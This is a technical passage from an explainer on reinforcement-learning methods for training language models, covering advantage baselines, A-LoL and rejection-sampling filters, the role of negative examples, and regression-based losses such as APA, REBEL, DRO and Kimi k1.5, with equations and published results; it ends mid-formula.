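The bracket subtracts the predicted effect of the token and of every later token, so a lucky or unlucky continuation no longer changes the credit that token $t$ receives. The predicted advantages of later tokens average zero whichever token came at $t$, so subtracting them causes no bias. Subtracting the token's own predicted advantage would cause bias, so the second term adds its exact average back. If the critic were perfect, the bracket would always be zero, and the second term would be the exact gradient at that position. In the two-action example, the second term equals $p(1-p)$ after either action, so the variance is zero.

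With a real critic, the gain was smaller. The predicted advantages reduced the variance further than a learned value baseline did for the models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, but not for the one with 1.7 billion, where a few extreme prediction errors probably cancelled the benefit. The final scores on MATH-500 were close to those of Dr. GRPO:

| Policy size | Dr. GRPO | ABC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.4% | 53.2% |
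| 1.7 billion | 67.1% | 68.8% |
| 4 billion | 80.3% | 78.5% |

ABC needed only 100 updates of 8,192 responses each, while Dr. GRPO needed about 6,000 updates. ABC generated about 0.8 million responses during training, half as many as Dr. GRPO. However, its critic had 8 billion parameters, more than any of the policies, and was first trained on 8.2 million stored responses from five models. The method therefore makes most sense for developers who already have such a collection. Pan and colleagues tested it only on math problems with checked answers.

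Using the critic's predicted advantages directly, without the sampled reward, reduces noise but passes the critic's errors on to the policy. In experiments, this biased version learned faster than ABC at first, then slowed down while ABC kept improving.

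## Training only on responses that beat the baseline

The methods described so far learn from responses both above and below the baseline. Other methods keep only the responses that beat the baseline and train the policy to imitate them.

The attraction is stability. If every kept response $y_i$ has a positive weight $w_i$, training raises

$$\sum_i w_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

A log-probability can't exceed zero, so this sum has an upper bound, and the procedure is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with weighted examples. A single response with a negative weight removes the bound, because training can then raise the sum indefinitely by pushing that response's probability towards zero. This does little harm when the policy generates its own training data, since it soon stops producing a response that has become improbable. In a fixed dataset, however, the response remains, and training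 keeps lowering its probability. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, trace the collapse of plain REINFORCE on old data to this effect, and note that dropping the negative examples prevents it. Filtering therefore lets developers train on text that people or other models have already written, without generating new responses.

### How A-LoL works

*Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a method called Advantage-Leftover Lunch (A-LoL). A-LoL treats the whole response as one action, so each response has one reward and one advantage.

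1. A language model learns the training responses by supervised fine-tuning. A frozen copy of it becomes the reference policy, and training continues from the same parameters.
2. The reference policy writes one response to each prompt in a small validation set, and a reward model scores these responses.
3. A value head, which is a small network on top of the frozen reference policy, learns to predict these rewards from the prompts by minimising the squared error.
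4. The system computes $A = R(x,y) - V_{\text{ref}}(x)$ once for every response in the training set and discards the responses with negative advantages.
5. Training samples the remaining responses with probability proportional to $A$ and follows the gradient

$$A \cdot \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

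The advantage affects both how often a response is sampled and how much weight it then gets, so a response with twice the advantage has four times the influence.

Since the reference policy never changes, its value head needs no updating. But the baseline also stays at the level the model had reached before this stage of training. The fraction in the formula would be a proper importance ratio if the reference policy had written the training responses, but usually it has only learned to imitate them.

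### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The main experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, with 143,000 conversations for training, 280 for validation and about 8,200 for testing. Each conversation has one response that annotators preferred and one they rejected, both written by language models. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and the training rewards came from a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. A-LoL used only the preferred responses and discarded about 46,000 of them, roughly a third. Training the value head on 280 rewards took about ten minutes, and computing the advantages of the training set took four hours.

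Baheti and colleagues compared A-LoL with PPO and with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of responses by making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. They ran each method with three random seeds and scored the test responses with a larger reward model. Diversity in the table is the share of three-word sequences that are unique.

| | Average reward | Average length | Diversity |
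|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses in the test set | 50.3 | 46.7 | 0.773 |
| Reference policy | 44.7 | 51.1 | 0.404 |
| Further supervised fine-tuning | 51.9 | 43.3 | 0.552 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42.3 | 0.657 |
| A-LoL with a ratio for each token | 57.6 | 40.1 | 0.727 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 66.7 | 0.503 |
| PPO | 48.0 | 16.9 | 0.546 |

DPO's responses scored about one point higher in reward than A-LoL's but were much longer and more repetitive. The PPO result is weak evidence against PPO. The PPO policy did well on prompts that test harmlessness but gave very short answers to every prompt, much like the failed PPO policy in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments. PPO also took almost six times as long to train.

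Human annotators then compared the policies' responses with the preferred ones from the test set. On helpfulness, A-LoL won 53.5% of comparisons and lost 30.7%, while DPO won 47.8% and lost 42.8%. On safety, the version of A-LoL with a ratio for each token won 63.3% and DPO won 53.5%. Each method had fewer than 140 helpfulness comparisons and fewer than 50 safety comparisons, so chance could explain these gaps in wins. The gap was clearer when GPT-4 judged about 250 helpfulness comparisons per method, with the per-token version winning 54.7% and DPO 41.2%.

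### What each part of A-LoL contributes

Using the raw reward instead of the advantage, and keeping all the preferred responses, lowered the average reward from 57.3 to 55.1. Together, subtracting the baseline and filtering the responses added about two points.

Another test sampled training responses at random, once with the negative advantages included and once with them set to zero. Setting them to zero helped, but sampling by advantage beat both versions. However, the clipping in this test put negative examples at a disadvantage. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the clipped ratio never falls below 0.1, so training keeps pushing a bad response down with at least a tenth of full strength, however improbable the response has become. Le Roux and colleagues argue that any such floor must eventually ruin the policy. The result justifies discarding negative examples under A-LoL's form of clipping,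 but it is weaker evidence about other ways of using them.

Training without clipping failed completely. With clipping, the ratio had little of its intended effect, because clipping replaced 89% of the whole-response ratios with one of two constants (66% were above the upper limit of 1.9 and 23% were below the lower limit). Removing the ratio lowered the reward by only 0.9 points. When each token had its own ratio, clipping changed only 24% of the ratios, and the responses were the most diverse of any A-LoL version.

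Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, object that clipping hides small differences between good responses. Their alternative has no threshold and gives every response a positive weight that grows exponentially with its reward. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way with reward-model scores averaged 68.4% on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning, compared with 62.4% for A-LoL and 57.4% for DPO. But these tests do not measure human preferences, and the model already scored 61.8% before this training. Du and colleagues also warn that negative weights could make A-LoL unstable, but the standard version discards the responses that would receive them.

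The discarded responses are some of the best evidence for the filter. Baheti and colleagues read the 50 discarded responses with the lowest advantages and found that 26 contained offensive statements or malicious advice, 2 contained inappropriate opinions, and the other 22 were also of poor quality. Annotators had preferred all 50 to an alternative, so the alternatives were presumably even worse. Comparing each response with a baseline can show that both responses in a pair are bad, which can't be learned from comparing them only with each other.

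The filter can also make a poor dataset useful. In a second experiment, a small dialogue model learned from either 88,000 upvoted or 87,000 downvoted Reddit replies, with a reward that added up five automatic scores for qualities such as fluency and safety. A-LoL discarded 36% of the upvoted replies and 48% of the downvoted ones. The best models reached average rewards of 3.28 with upvoted replies and 3.18 with downvoted ones, while supervised fine-tuning on the upvoted replies reached 2.95. The experiment used the same five scores for training and testing, so it does not show that people would have liked the results equally well.

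### The filter changes the objective

The proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged needs the responses below the baseline as well as those above it. If the filter replaces $R-b$ with $\max(R-b, 0)$, then for a fixed $b$ and responses from the current policy, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(R-b,0)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(R-b,0)\big].$$

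Filtered training maximises the average amount by which rewards exceed the baseline, counting responses below the baseline as zero no matter how far they fall short. The expected update now depends on the baseline, and raising $b$ slightly changes the update in proportion to $-\nabla_\theta \Pr(R > b)$.

Training only on responses that beat the baseline makes the policy favour gambles, even if the baseline is exact. Suppose a policy can answer a type of question either carefully or with a bold guess. A careful answer always earns a reward of 6. A guess earns 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and the policy can't tell in advance which guesses will succeed. If it uses each approach half the time, its value is 4.5.

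| | Average reward | Average advantage | Average advantage after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 6 | $+1.5$ | 1.5 |
| Bold guess | 3 | $-1.5$ | $0.3 \times 5.5 = 1.65$ |

With the ordinary policy gradient, the policy learns to answer carefully and earns an average reward of 6, whereas filtered training shifts it towards guessing. With the baseline frozen at 4.5, the policy ends up always guessing and earns 3 on average. If the baseline follows the policy's value instead, the shift stops when 57% of answers are guesses and the average reward is about 4.3.

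With rewards of 0 and 1, this distortion disappears. Let $p$ be the policy's success rate on a prompt. Imitating only the correct responses, all with equal weight, gives the expected update

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \nabla_\theta\, p,$$

which is the ordinary policy gradient with a baseline of zero. Penalising only the wrong responses gives $-\nabla_\theta(1-p)$, which is also $\nabla_\theta\, p$, and corresponds to a baseline of one. Mixtures lie in between: a weight of $\lambda$ on correct responses and $-1$ on wrong ones amounts to a baseline of $1/(1+\lambda)$, apart from a constant factor. So for tasks with a checker, deciding how much to learn from successes and failures means choosing a baseline, and no choice changes the expected gradient.

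The choices still differ in how a single sample changes the policy. Suppose the next token is A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.1, or C with probability 0.5, where A and B are correct and C is wrong. The policy computes a raw score for each token and converts these scores into probabilities. The table shows how one update changes each score, in units of the learning rate.

| Update | A | B | C |
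|---|---|---|---|
| Reward after writing A | $+0.6$ | $-0.1$ | $-0.5$ |
| Reward after writing B | $-0.4$ | $+0.9$ | $-0.5$ |
| Penalty after writing C | $+0.4$ | $+0.1$ | $-0.5$ |

Weighted by how often they occur, the two rewards add up to the same changes as the penalty, which are $+0.2$, $+0.05$ and $-0.25$. But each reward for one correct token lowers the score of the other, whereas the penalty raises both. In a group of eight responses, B doesn't appear 43% of the time, and rewards can then only lower its score. Training only on successes can therefore lose correct answers by chance.

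Also, the averages are equal only for the first gradient step on each batch, and they differ if each response's loss is divided by its length, as it often is.

### Accuracy without negative examples

The simplest filter needs no baseline estimate. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), a form of rejection sampling from 2023, samples several responses to each prompt from the policy, fine-tunes the policy on those with the highest reward, and repeats the process with the updated policy. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared RAFT with other methods on mathematics problems, using a checker and four responses per prompt. They also tested RAFT++, which adds importance ratios and PPO's clipping.

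Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, ran a closer test of what negative examples add. Their method starts from the fact that the old policy is a mixture of two distributions, one over correct answers and one over wrong ones:

$$\pi_{\text{old}} = p\,\pi^+ + (1-p)\,\pi^-.$$

If $\pi^+$ is the policy being trained, the equation determines $\pi^-$, and NFT fits this implied distribution to the wrong answers. This makes the wrong answers less probable under $\pi^+$. On the first step after each batch, NFT's gradient equals GRPO's. Without the wrong answers, NFT reduces to rejection sampling.

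All the experiments in the next table used rewards from a checker. The percentages are averages over three benchmarks in the first two rows and over six in the other rows.

| Experiment | Before training | Correct responses only | Correct and wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 23.6% | 56.1% (RAFT++) | 56.3% (GRPO) |
| Xiong and colleagues, Llama, 3 billion | 13.1% | 27.6% (RAFT++) | 28.4% (GRPO) |
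| Chen and colleagues, Qwen, 7 billion | 31.6% | 48.3% | 51.7% (NFT) |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen, 32 billion | 29.6% | 52.8% | 59.2% (NFT) |

Correct responses alone provided most of the improvement in every case, and nearly 80% of it for the largest model. The gap was widest for that model, and Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that larger models can gain more from their mistakes. Plain RAFT scored 52.3% with the 7-billion-parameter model, lower than RAFT++, so the details of the update mattered more in that experiment than the negative examples.

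Negative examples can also do harm. REINFORCE with rewards of $+1$ and $-1$ and no baseline scored only 24.2% on the Llama model, below even plain RAFT. Xiong and colleagues found that removing prompts with only wrong responses brought the largest improvement, and concluded that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mainly because it ignores such prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because subtracting the group mean also cancels their effect, yet this change alone did not raise the reward in their tests.

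### Diversity without negative examples

In both studies, training on correct responses alone lowered the policy's entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token. This is the main drawback of filtering, and accuracy on one attempt does not measure it. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed once its entropy was low, and GRPO overtook it. Raising PPO's upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% kept the entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ later in training, so the lack of negative examples was not the only cause of the slowdown.

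Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, using either only correct responses or only wrong ones. They measured pass@$k$, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@256 measures how many problems the model can solve at all.

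| Training | Equivalent baseline | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct responses only | 0 | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong responses only | 1 | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 0.91 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |
| GRPO | group mean | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

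After training on correct responses alone, the model could no longer solve almost 6% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts. Training on wrong responses alone gave slightly higher accuracy on MATH and did not reduce the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. On AIME, the two methods differ by only three problems at 256 attempts. The method in the fourth row, which uses a baseline close to one, achieved high accuracy and still solved nearly all the problems that the original model could solve.

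Training only on wrong responses can also hurt performance. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after a few hundred steps of such training, and Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that the result depends on the model. A 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got worse when trained on only correct or only wrong responses. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to guess answers without reasoning when trained only on correct responses, and eventually produced garbled text when trained only on wrong ones. On the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Zhu and colleagues used, Tang and colleagues got the best results by giving positive advantages half the weight of negative ones. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, this amounts to raising the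 baseline from 0.5 to 0.67.

Negative examples slow the loss of diversity but do not prevent it. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports results for standard training, which uses both correct and incorrect responses. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses partly to problems that the policy rarely solves. At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct response, so the policy may narrow its range of answers before a correct one is rewarded.

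The kind of mistake also matters. Earlier work summarised in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) found that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues similarly suspect that grading only the final answer is too coarse, since it penalises the correct steps in a failed solution along with the error.

### When filtering still makes sense

When a checker scores the responses, the noise that filtering adds to the gradient depends on the prompt's success rate $p$. Under the same assumption as for the batch mean, the gradient's noise is proportional to $p$ when training only on correct responses, $1-p$ when training only on wrong ones, and $p(1-p)$ with the exact value as baseline. At a success rate of 10%, training on correct responses gives a noise of 0.10, just above the minimum of 0.09, while training on wrong ones gives 0.90. At a success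 rate of 90%, correct responses give 0.90 and wrong ones give 0.10.

Discarding failures therefore adds little noise on hard prompts but a lot on easy ones, where plain RAFT keeps training the policy on answers it already gives. A-LoL's weighting reduces this problem, because a correct response to a prompt with a predicted success rate of 90% has an advantage of only 0.1. Developers who use RAFT could get a similar effect by dropping prompts the policy nearly always solves.

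Filtering is easiest to justify for fixed datasets, where negative weights can destabilize training and generating new responses may be impractical. Even there, nothing pushes the policy away from bad responses, so it stays close to the policy that generated the data, and hard problems may offer few good examples to imitate. Le Roux and colleagues keep the negative examples but shrink each one's weight as the policy becomes less likely to produce it, which also keeps training stable.

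There is much less evidence for human preferences. The comparisons of RAFT, NFT and training on one kind of response all used checkers, so A-LoL's test with random sampling is the only direct comparison with and without negative examples under a preference-trained reward model. Zhu and colleagues point out that a reward model's scores do not divide responses into right and wrong, because the same response can fall above or below the average depending on what else is in the batch. The filter favours gambles when scores are graded, so the good results of rejection sampling in mathematics may not carry over to human preferences.

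## Fitting the policy to estimated advantages by regression

An advantage shows which way a response's probability should move, but not how far. PPO therefore takes small steps and clips them. Regression methods instead use the known formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to calculate how probable each response should be, then fit the policy to these targets, usually by least squares.

Regression gives the log-probability of a bad response a low but finite target, so developers can keep bad responses in a fixed dataset, whereas A-LoL discards them. The target formula also holds for responses from any source, so a policy that meets every target has zero error on any data. In principle, developers can therefore train on old responses without importance ratios or clipping.

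The formula contains a constant for each prompt, and calculating it exactly would require summing over every possible response. Regression methods differ mainly in how they handle this constant.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let $\lambda$ be the weight of the KL penalty, which earlier formulas called $\beta$. (It has nothing to do with the $\lambda$ of GAE.) For one prompt, training should maximise

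$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,A(x,y) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the advantage and dividing by whatever makes the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{A(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{A(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Solving this for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and substituting it into the first expression turns the objective into

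$$\lambda \log Z(x) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Using the raw reward $r$ in place of the advantage gives the same $\pi^*$, because subtracting a baseline $b$ from every reward divides both the numerator and $Z$ by $e^{b/\lambda}$. In terms of the raw reward, the formula becomes

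$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x), \qquad V^*(x) = \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}\big].$$

The unknown constant is therefore a baseline. $V^*$ is the optimal value, the highest penalised reward that any policy can earn on the prompt. It lies between the reference policy's mean reward and its maximum, and moves towards the maximum as the penalty gets weaker. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time and a checker gives rewards of 0 or 1:

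| $\lambda$ | Optimal value $V^*$ | Success rate of $\pi^*$ | $Z$, with the mean reward as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.208 | 21.6% | 1.001 |
| 1 | 0.295 | 40.5% | 1.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.557 | 87.5% | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.839 | 99.98% | 596 |

When the penalty is strong, the mean reward is a good substitute for $V^*$ and $Z$ is close to 1, but developers often use penalties too weak for either to hold.

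How much does a wrong constant matter? Take the squared error for one response, with $c$ as the estimate of $V^*$:

$$\tfrac12\Big(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y) - c\big)\Big)^2.$$

Gradient descent on this error moves the parameters in the direction

$$\lambda\Big(r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - c\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

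The term in brackets is the reward after the KL penalty, minus a baseline. So when the current policy generated the responses, the average update follows the ordinary policy gradient for any value of $c$. Regression differs from the policy gradient only when it takes further steps on the same responses or uses responses from another policy. In those cases, an error in $c$ no longer averages out.

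### Advantage-weighted regression

The oldest of these methods fits the policy to $\pi^*$ by weighted imitation, without a squared error. Xue Bin Peng and colleagues introduced advantage-weighted regression (AWR) in 2019 for control tasks. Minimising the KL divergence from $\pi^*$ to the trained policy amounts to maximising the log-probabilities of the reference policy's responses, each with weight $e^{A/\lambda}/Z$. AWR samples from the previous policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ instead and sets $Z$ to 1, which leaves

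$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[e^{A(x,y)/\lambda} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Setting $Z$ to 1 does little harm here because it multiplies the weights of all responses to a prompt by the same factor. This changes how much the prompt counts in the regression, but not which policy best fits the prompt's weighted responses.

The more important change is that each round reweights the latest policy instead of the reference policy. If the advantages stayed the same, ten rounds would multiply the original probabilities by $e^{10A/\lambda}$, as if the penalty were only a tenth as strong. The weights are also very sensitive to $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, a response with an advantage of 1 has about 7 times the weight of a response with an advantage of $-1$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the ratio is almost 500 million.

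Du and colleagues use exponential weights from the same family but estimate $Z$ from the batch. For each prompt, their method scores every response in the batch as if it answered that prompt, then multiplies the exponential of the score by the reference policy's probability of giving that response. If the formula is applied as written, responses written for other prompts are extremely improbable answers to this one, so the prompt's own response dominates the estimate and that response's reward nearly cancels out of its weight. The training code probably rescales the probabilities in some way.

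### APA's squared loss and the assumption that Z is 1

Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, replaced weighted imitation with least squares. Their method, APA, treats each token as an action and minimises the average of

$$\Big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \frac{\hat A_t}{\lambda}\Big)^2$$

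over tokens that the latest policy wrote. The advantages $\hat A_t$ come from GAE and a separate critic, as in PPO. Unlike AWR, APA always measures the change from the reference policy, so the penalty does not weaken from round to round. It needs no importance ratio, and $\lambda$ is its only major setting.

The loss leaves out $\log Z$. Zhu and colleagues justify this by expanding the exponential:

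$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{A/\lambda}\big] \approx 1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[A]}{\lambda} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[A^2]}{2\lambda^2}.$$

A policy's advantages average zero under that policy, so the middle term nearly vanishes while the latest policy stays close to the reference policy. The last term is small if typical advantages are much smaller than $\lambda$. Because $\log Z$ has to be small compared with $A/\lambda$ itself, the weaker condition that Zhu and colleagues state isn't enough. They require only that $A/\lambda$ be small compared with the log-probabilities of tokens, which can be very large negative numbers.

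In the proof with the wrong sign, suppose the policy writes the right sign 80% of the time, which raises the chance of success from 60% to 70%, and the wrong sign 20% of the time, which lowers it to 20%. The advantages are $+0.1$ and $-0.4$. At $\lambda = 1$, $Z$ is 1.02 and the approximation is very accurate. At $\lambda = 0.1$, $Z$ is 2.18, and the target probability for the right sign is $0.8 \times e = 2.17$. No policy can assign a probability above one, so the fit must be a compromise. Most tokens have much smaller advantages, so the approximation is safer for single tokens than for whole responses.

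Zhu and colleagues also observe that the policy changed slowly because their learning rate was so low, and conclude that $Z$ hardly matters. This is a better argument, since a wrong constant averages out as long as the policy stays close to the one that generated the responses.

### What APA's theorem guarantees

The theorem has two parts. With unlimited data, the policy that minimises APA's loss equals $\pi^*$ for every token that the latest policy could have written. With $n$ sampled tokens, the policy that best fits the sample has an expected loss of at most

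$$C\,L\,(B_2 - \log B_1)^2 \sqrt{\frac{d \log(nL/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $B_1$ is the lowest probability that any policy gives to any token, $B_2$ is the largest advantage, $L$ limits how fast log-probabilities change with the parameters, and $C$ is a universal constant. (The proof divides $B_2$ by $\lambda$, which the printed statement omits. At $\lambda = 0.1$ this makes the bound considerably larger.)

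Both parts assume that some setting of the parameters produces $\pi^*$ exactly. The proof also assumes that this policy has zero loss, which is true only if $Z$ is exactly 1 everywhere. The theorem therefore cannot justify the approximation.

The bound is also far too loose for language models, because it becomes small only when there are many more sampled tokens than parameters. In the experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, each round trained a model with millions of adjustable parameters on 64 responses of up to 128 tokens, or at most 8,192 tokens in total. The theorem also does not cover errors in the advantages, show that gradient descent finds the best fit, or bound the reward the policy earns. It mainly shows that APA's target is a fixed, known policy as long as the advantages stay fixed, whereas AWR's target changes every round.

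### APA against PPO and AWR

Zhu and colleagues compared APA, PPO and AWR with the same kind of advantage estimate, so the experiments mostly test the update rule. All rewards came from models trained on human judgements.

The largest experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to answer questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The reward model was trained on scores based on users' upvotes, plus a point if the asker had accepted the answer. The researchers adjusted the settings until the three policies had moved a similar distance from the reference policy. APA then quickly reached a higher reward than the other two. AWR was unstable at every setting they tried. GPT-4, as judge, also preferred APA's answers to those of PPO and of the model before reinforcement learning.

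The experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues used Pythia models with 125 million, 1 billion and 6 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. APA reached the highest reward at every size. With the two smaller models, PPO's reward began to fall partway through training. PPO was more stable with the largest model, where it also stayed slightly closer to the reference policy than APA.

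This is weaker evidence against PPO than it looks. PPO used a library's default settings, including a penalty that grows when the policy moves too far from the reference policy. In a test with the smallest model, PPO without any penalty reached a higher reward than APA, though it moved much further from the reference policy. APA therefore did better mainly by getting more reward for a given distance, and one poorly tuned part of PPO could account for much of that difference.

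APA failed when the data did not come from the policy. Zhu and colleagues trained the two smaller models on all the responses in the dialogue dataset, scored by the reward model, without generating new ones. APA's performance dropped sharply, and AWR did better. They attribute this to coverage, because the loss constrains only the tokens in the dataset and the trained policy soon generates others. The missing constant may have contributed, because its error doesn't average out on such data. Regression is attractive in theory because it can use any data, but the 2023 version of the method did not achieve this in practice.

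### REBEL

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, removed the constant altogether. It is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears from the difference between two responses $y$ and $y'$. REBEL minimises

$$\Big(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)\Big)^2.$$

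It needs no critic and no estimate of $Z$, only two responses per prompt. Like AWR, it measures the change from the previous policy.

At the start of each round the log-ratios are zero, so the gradient is proportional to the difference in rewards times the difference in score functions, which is the leave-one-out gradient for a group of two. Gao and colleagues argue that REBEL improves on RLOO because a more elaborate optimiser, Gauss-Newton, would make REBEL's first step a natural policy gradient step, which accounts for how much each parameter affects the policy's output. But they trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, so any improvement must come from later steps on the same responses.

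Their main theorem applies to a whole training run. If the average squared error of each regression is at most $\varepsilon$, then after $T$ rounds at least one of the policies falls short of any comparison policy by no more than the order of

$$\sqrt{1/T} + \sqrt{C\varepsilon}.$$

$C$ is the largest ratio of the probability the comparison policy gives a response to the probability the policy that supplies $y'$ gives it. This ratio can be extremely large for long texts, so the guarantee is informative only for comparison policies that resemble the policy that supplies $y'$.

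On the Reddit summaries, the reward model was trained on human preferences, and GPT-4 judged each model's summary against a human-written one. REBEL won 55.1% of these comparisons with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 70.2% with a 2.8-billion-parameter one, compared with 51.7% and 67.4% for PPO. With 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL won 78.1%, about the same as the figures Gao and colleagues took from earlier papers for RLOO with four responses (77.9%) and PPO (77.6%).

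They also compared REBEL directly with APA, using the same base model, reward model and prompts that Banghua Zhu's group had used to train a chat model called Starling:

| Test | Before training | APA | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.69 | 7.43 | 8.06 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 12.2% | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 11.7% | 14.2% | 12.8% |

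REBEL did better than APA on two of the three measures. The comparison involves only one published APA model, and the methods also differ in whether they use a critic, so the gap can't be attributed to the constant alone.

### DRO

REBEL requires two responses to the same prompt, but much human feedback consists of a single response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, designed Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) for such data. DRO learns the constant with a second network $V_\phi$, and trains both networks on one loss:

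$$\tfrac12\Big(r(x,y) - V_\phi(x) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^2.$$

They prove that the only pair with zero loss is $\pi^*$ and $V^*$, provided the data can contain every response that the reference policy can generate. This is because zero loss forces the policy to have the exponential form, and only one value of $V$ makes its probabilities sum to one. With finite data the fit is only approximate, and an error in $V_\phi$ biases the policy because the responses come from a fixed dataset.

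Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), another method for single ratings, which assumes that $Z$ is the same for every prompt in a batch. They used T5 language models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters and the UltraFeedback dataset, whose ratings come from GPT-4 rather than people. With Google's PaLM 2 as judge, DRO won 63.4% of direct comparisons when both methods used the smaller model and 57.5% when they used the larger. Tuning is unlikely to explain DRO's higher win rate, because the researchers tried three penalty weights for KTO and only a default for DRO in this comparison.

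Another test better isolates the effect of the constant. In shorter runs with the smaller model, DRO beat the model it started from 76.6% of the time. The rate fell to 72.1% when the value network gave a single value for the whole batch. When one network served as both policy and value function, the rate was only 55.5%.

### The Kimi k1.5 loss

In January 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described how it had trained its reasoning model Kimi k1.5. The loss is a squared error in which the mean reward $\bar r$ of several responses to the prompt replaces $V^*$:

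$$\Big(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y) - \bar r}{\lambda}\Big)^2.$$

This is APA's approximation in another form, since subtracting the mean and then setting $Z$ to 1 gives the same target. Unlike APA's loss, Kimi's treats the response as one action, measures the change from the previous policy and needs no critic.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, worked out which policy this loss actually favours. Even with unlimited data it is not $\pi^*$. It is the best policy under the KL penalty and an additional penalty on

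$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} - 1\Big)^2\Big],$$

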